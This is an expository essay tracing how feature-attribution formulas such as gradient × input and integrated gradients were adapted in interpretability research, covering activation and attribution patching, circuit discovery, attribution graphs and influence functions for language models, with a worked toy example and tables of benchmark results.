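Researchers who study neural networks' internals apply some of the formulas behind feature attribution to a network's components instead of its inputs. Citations, shared formulas and shared authors document several of these borrowings, but other similarities between the two fields are only resemblances.

### Scoring hidden units instead of pixels

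Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, argued that pixels may be the wrong units for an explanation. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, changes with the picture's brightness and is far from a concept such as "Labrador retriever". They instead scored how much the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, an image network, contributed to its output. Each layer contains many detectors, and the researchers generated pictures to show what each one responds to. One responded to floppy ears, so they could estimate how much floppy ears contributed to the label "Labrador retriever".

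They estimated a unit's effect on the output by multiplying its activation (how strongly it responds) by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient × input applied to a hidden unit. The method's descent from input attribution is well documented, since the article cites integrated gradients and was reviewed by Qiqi Yan, one of the inventors of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM had also used a hidden layer, but only to draw a heat map over the input image.

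Olah and colleagues also scored the effect of one hidden layer on another. They worried that an attribution might depend on the order in which units change, as it does for the sickness score. They thought this was not a problem for neighbouring layers, because the step between them is almost linear. For layers further apart, they gave no measurements and relied on their experience that attributions from high-level units were more consistent than attributions from pixels.

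### Activation patching

Activation patching swaps one internal value and measures the change in the output. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The procedure has three steps:

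1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but replace one activation with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "John" towards "Mary".

Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the model stores the information about who is giving the bag. In the early layers, this information is at the giver's name, and around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the last word of the prompt. The experiment can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because both prompts require one.

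This method resembles older ones that hide or scramble an input, such as quantitative input influence, but Nanda traces it to a study of gender bias in language models. That study drew on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect.

### Estimating the swap from a gradient

Each swap requires another run of the model, and even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components. Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once:

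estimated change = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup in testing every head at every position for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

Nanda worked on the method at Anthropic in early 2022. Olah, then a colleague, suggested looking at gradient-based approximations, and Nanda lists integrated gradients and the 2018 article as related work. The formula predates Nanda's use of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls the version for connections "essentially identical" to gradient × input with a baseline.

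Suppose a network computes a sickness score from a doctor's note as 5F + 5C − 8FC, where the internal units F and C represent fever and cough. Both units are 1 for a note about a patient with both symptoms and 0 for a note about a healthy person. The table shows each unit's contribution to the patient's score, which is the score before the unit is set to 0 minus the score after.

| Unit swapped to 0 | True contribution | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
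|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Cough | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Both | +2 | −6 | +2 |

Swapping fever alone raises the score from 2 to 5, a contribution of −3. Attribution patching estimates this exactly because the formula is linear in fever when cough is fixed. The two estimates add up to −6, but swapping both units lowers the score from 2 to 0, a contribution of +2.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient while both units change together, which restores the total of 2. However, it predicts an effect of +1 for swapping each unit separately, when the actual effect is −3. A method can therefore be better at predicting the effect of a group but worse at predicting the effect of each member.

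### Finding circuits with integrated gradients

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection by attribution patching and kept the highest-scoring ones. On two of three tasks, this was better than the leading automatic method at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. But on the task where Syed et al. checked the scores against exact swaps, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

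Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average over five points between the two prompts, citing integrated gradients as the source. They made this change because researchers often measure damage to a model by KL divergence, the distance between its new output probabilities and its original ones. Before any swap, this distance is zero, the lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching scores every connection as irrelevant. This is the saturation problem again, and using points further along the path avoids it.

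To test a circuit, they kept its connections, gave every other connection its value from the second prompt, and checked whether the model still behaved as before. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the behaviour. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, the circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. For choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are", plain attribution patching produced no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. But on the task with John and Mary, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the task's own measure, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

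The scores from integrated gradients correlated better with the true effect of each swap (above 0.8 on every task), but they were not consistently closer to it. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the method does well because it ranks the few most important connections correctly. The sickness score suggests that it may also do well because the test changes thousands of connections together, and integrated gradients is designed to get the total effect of such changes right.

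Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on larger models. Their score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
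| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Integrated gradients did best on average, but it helped greatly in only one of these four columns and did slightly worse in two. Exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5 even though it has no approximation error. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests one connection at a time and, as in the fever and cough example, exact results for single swaps may not predict the effect of many together.

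### How large the errors are

*AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important components, and proposed a corrected version. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the method's error in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.

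They traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a swap, which a formula for the swapped component alone can't capture. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. If fever and cough in the sickness score are treated as two numbers inside one component, the gradient predicts that changing both to 0 will raise the score by 6. The correction of −8 equals the joint effect that the gradient missed, and adding it gives the true change of −2.

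On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3.0%. Integrated gradients along the path of each separate swap gave an error of 3.3%. This version of integrated gradients changes one component at a time, so it would give −3 for fever, not +1. On the same task in Pythia-410M, another small model, a single correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the swap was too large for the expansion to approximate accurately. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

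Such errors can change which components a researcher studies. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would miss it. The correction moves it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also provide a score that flags doubtful estimates. In one test on GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

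Layer-wise relevance propagation is now also used in relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradients in attribution patching with that method's rules for passing scores backwards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP in place of integrated gradients to look for circuits made of individual neurons.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or a neuron may do several unrelated jobs, which makes a circuit hard to read even if it is correct. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore broke the computation into learned features. (In this field, a feature is usually a pattern inside the network, such as a direction in its activations that stands for "Texas", and not an input.) An attribution graph shows how such features contribute to one another and to the output for one prompt. Building one takes four steps:

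1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately. Only a few of its learned features are active at a time, and each can affect its own layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt, then fix its attention patterns and normalisation at the values they took. Add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
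3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, input token and correction on each later feature and on the output.
4. Change some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Step 2 makes the direct effects linear, so multiplying an activation by a gradient gives these effects exactly within the substitute model. Nanda had noted in 2023 that freezing the attention patterns should make attribution patching work well for this reason. Zhang and Wang also list circuit tracing among the methods that use attribution patching as a building block.

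In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt. A heat map over the words could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital" but not Texas, which isn't in the question.

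Anthropic released tools for making these graphs in May 2025, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

The substitute model matches the original because of the corrections, which nobody can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when activations come entirely from the transcoder, without corrections, the model makes the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for two small open models, which roughly means that 80% of the influence reaching the output passes through learned features rather than corrections. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns that this score measures how well the transcoder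 reproduces each layer, not whether the substitute can replace the whole model. In its tests, transcoders changed the model's predictions much more than simplified versions built from the original neurons did. It also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, which weakens the case for training a second network to find them.

### Influence functions for language models

Influence functions score training examples. The 2018 article had suggested extending them to hidden layers, for instance to find the pictures that made a detector respond to floppy ears. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The paper continued earlier work by some of the same people, as Bae had led the 2022 analysis of why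 influence estimates differ from the results of retraining.

The main obstacle was the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The researchers approximated it separately for each layer, as a combination of much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. They also saved time by calculating gradients only for training passages that looked relevant. The most influential passages for small models tended to share words with the model's answer, while those for the largest model more often shared the answer's theme, even when the wording or language was different.

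The study also found that, surprisingly, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order. For example, a sentence that names a country and then its capital might do little to help the model name the country when given the capital.

Like earlier influence estimates for deep networks, these estimates don't show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without a given passage. Researchers have done much less work on tracing behaviour to training data than on studying components. Only 2% of the 617 papers that *Position* counted covered such tracing.

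### The problems that came with the formulas

The second prompt in activation patching plays the same role as a baseline and affects the answer just as much. Mueller and colleagues write that it largely defines the task. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces a name at all. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of the method in use and little agreement on how to choose among them.

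The direction of the swap matters too. Removing fever from the patient with both symptoms gives a contribution of −3, but adding it to the healthy person gives +5, and the Shapley value averages the two. Researchers who study circuits usually report one direction, which answers a clearer question but can miss components. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no effect, as with the two inputs in "1 OR 1". This happens in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name.

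Unrealistic inputs are still a problem, though a smaller one than before. A swapped activation is a value that the model produces for some prompt, unlike a grey patch in a photograph. But the combination of activations may never occur, for example when a fever unit's value comes from one patient and a temperature unit's value comes from another. Integrated gradients also runs the model on blends of two prompts that don't correspond to any actual text.

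### A new approach or the same mistakes

Some researchers see the study of internals as a break with earlier explanation methods because it tests causal claims. The difference is partly one of degree, since removing pixels is also an intervention. But a claim that 1% of a network's connections produce a behaviour is much more specific than a claim that a region of a picture matters, and a researcher can check it by disabling the other 99%. This test is less independent than it looks if the method for finding the connections was designed around it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that scoring connections by KL divergence directly optimises the measure that researchers later use to judge the circuit.

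In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put the new tools for studying model internals in the same category as saliency maps and SHAP. In their view, all of these methods explain a model whose training never required the explanation to be valid, and a learned feature may reproduce an activation without being a unit the model actually uses in its computation. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 sanity checks that several saliency methods failed.

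Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model trained to make its predictions partly through labelled concepts. Its training also hides words at random, so the model learns what a missing word means, and removing one no longer creates an unfamiliar input. The team reports benchmark scores within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Hiding words in training deals well with unrealistic inputs, but a missing word is still only one possible baseline, and a user may want to know why the model reacted to this word rather than another. The team works for Guide Labs, which develops such models, so it stands to benefit from the criticism.

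*Position* also classes mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and describes post-hoc methods as unreliable in general. However, it mainly criticizes methods that promise to help users, and largely exempts work on internals that aims at scientific understanding. That distinction is reasonable, because a scientist can treat a score as a hypothesis and spend weeks testing it. Nanda recommended attribution patching for this purpose, as a quick way to decide which exact swaps to run. Someone who stops at the scores for attention heads has the same difficulty as someone reading a SHAP plot of features such as income and age.
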